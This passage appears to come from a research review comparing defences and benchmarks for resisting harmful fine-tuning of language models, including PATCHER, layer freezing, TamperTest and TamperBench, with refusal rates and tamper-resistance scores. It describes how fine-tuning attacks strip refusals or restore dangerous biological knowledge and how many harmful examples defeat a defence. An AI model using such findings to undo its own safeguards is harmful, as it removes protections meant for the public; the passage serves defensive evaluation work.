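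PATCHER, the defence proposed in the same paper, did best in all nine comparisons. It simulates a long harmful fine-tuning run, records the total change δ that the run makes to the weights, and trains the model to refuse even after δ is added to its weights. To save computation, it reuses each δ for several updates. On one set of test questions, PATCHER lowered the rate of successful harmful requests from 56.0% to 18.2% when the attacker trained on BeaverTails, but only from 76.1% to 71.4% when the attacker trained on Toxic-DPO. Since PATCHER's benefit differed so much between two open-weight attacks, there is little reason to expect a defence to help equally in a fine-tuning service and on released weights.

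### Other studies that come close

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) also tests a defence against both mixed and purely harmful data, but someone has to apply this defence during fine-tuning. The defence keeps certain layers fixed while the rest learn the customer's task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples and varied how many were harmful.

With five harmful examples, the model still refused between 74% and 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% when all its layers could change. With 15 harmful examples it refused between 8% and 14%, and with 35 it refused at most 4%. The model learned the benign task equally well each time. When the data was purely harmful, the defence also held at five examples and failed as the number grew.

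Here the result carries over from mixed to harmful-only data, as long as the number of harmful examples stays the same. This fits the evidence from Booster that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share. The protection works for a customer who uploads a few harmful examples by accident, but anyone who chooses the data can add more.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) ranks 11 models by their resistance to open-weight attacks. It doesn't test attacks through a fine-tuning service, so it can't show whether a ranking from that setting would hold for open weights. It reports much the same order across four attack datasets, which is mildly encouraging. But every attack fine-tunes all the weights with AdamW at a learning rate of 2e-5, so the result gives little evidence about whether the order would hold with other training loops.

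Their score takes in the whole attack instead of just the end. The attacker tries to restore dangerous biological knowledge over 500 updates, and the researchers test the model every 100. At update *t*, the model's score is

$$\text{TRS}(t)=\big(1-a(t)\big)\,c(t)$$

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions and *c* is its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. The final score combines these values over the whole run, so a model that resists for 400 updates scores higher than one that fails after 50. Because the two parts are multiplied, a model that loses its general abilities can't get a high score.

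Small differences in this ranking mean little. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, just above undefended Llama 3.1 8B at 0.316. Halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap.

TAR came last, with 0.145. Its biosecurity accuracy averaged about 8% over the attack, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests the model often failed to give a valid answer. In *TamperBench*, by contrast, TAR's released model was the only one of the five published defences that clearly lowered the worst-case harm, by 0.12. Its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, but that loss doesn't count towards the 10% limit, which applies only to changes the attacker makes.

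Although one benchmark tests refusals and the other tests dangerous knowledge, they show that a defence can be near the top of one open-weight ranking and at the bottom of another, depending on whether the ranking counts ability lost before the attack. The standard recipe doesn't measure that loss either, so a publisher can't assume from a high rank there that the released model will be worth downloading.
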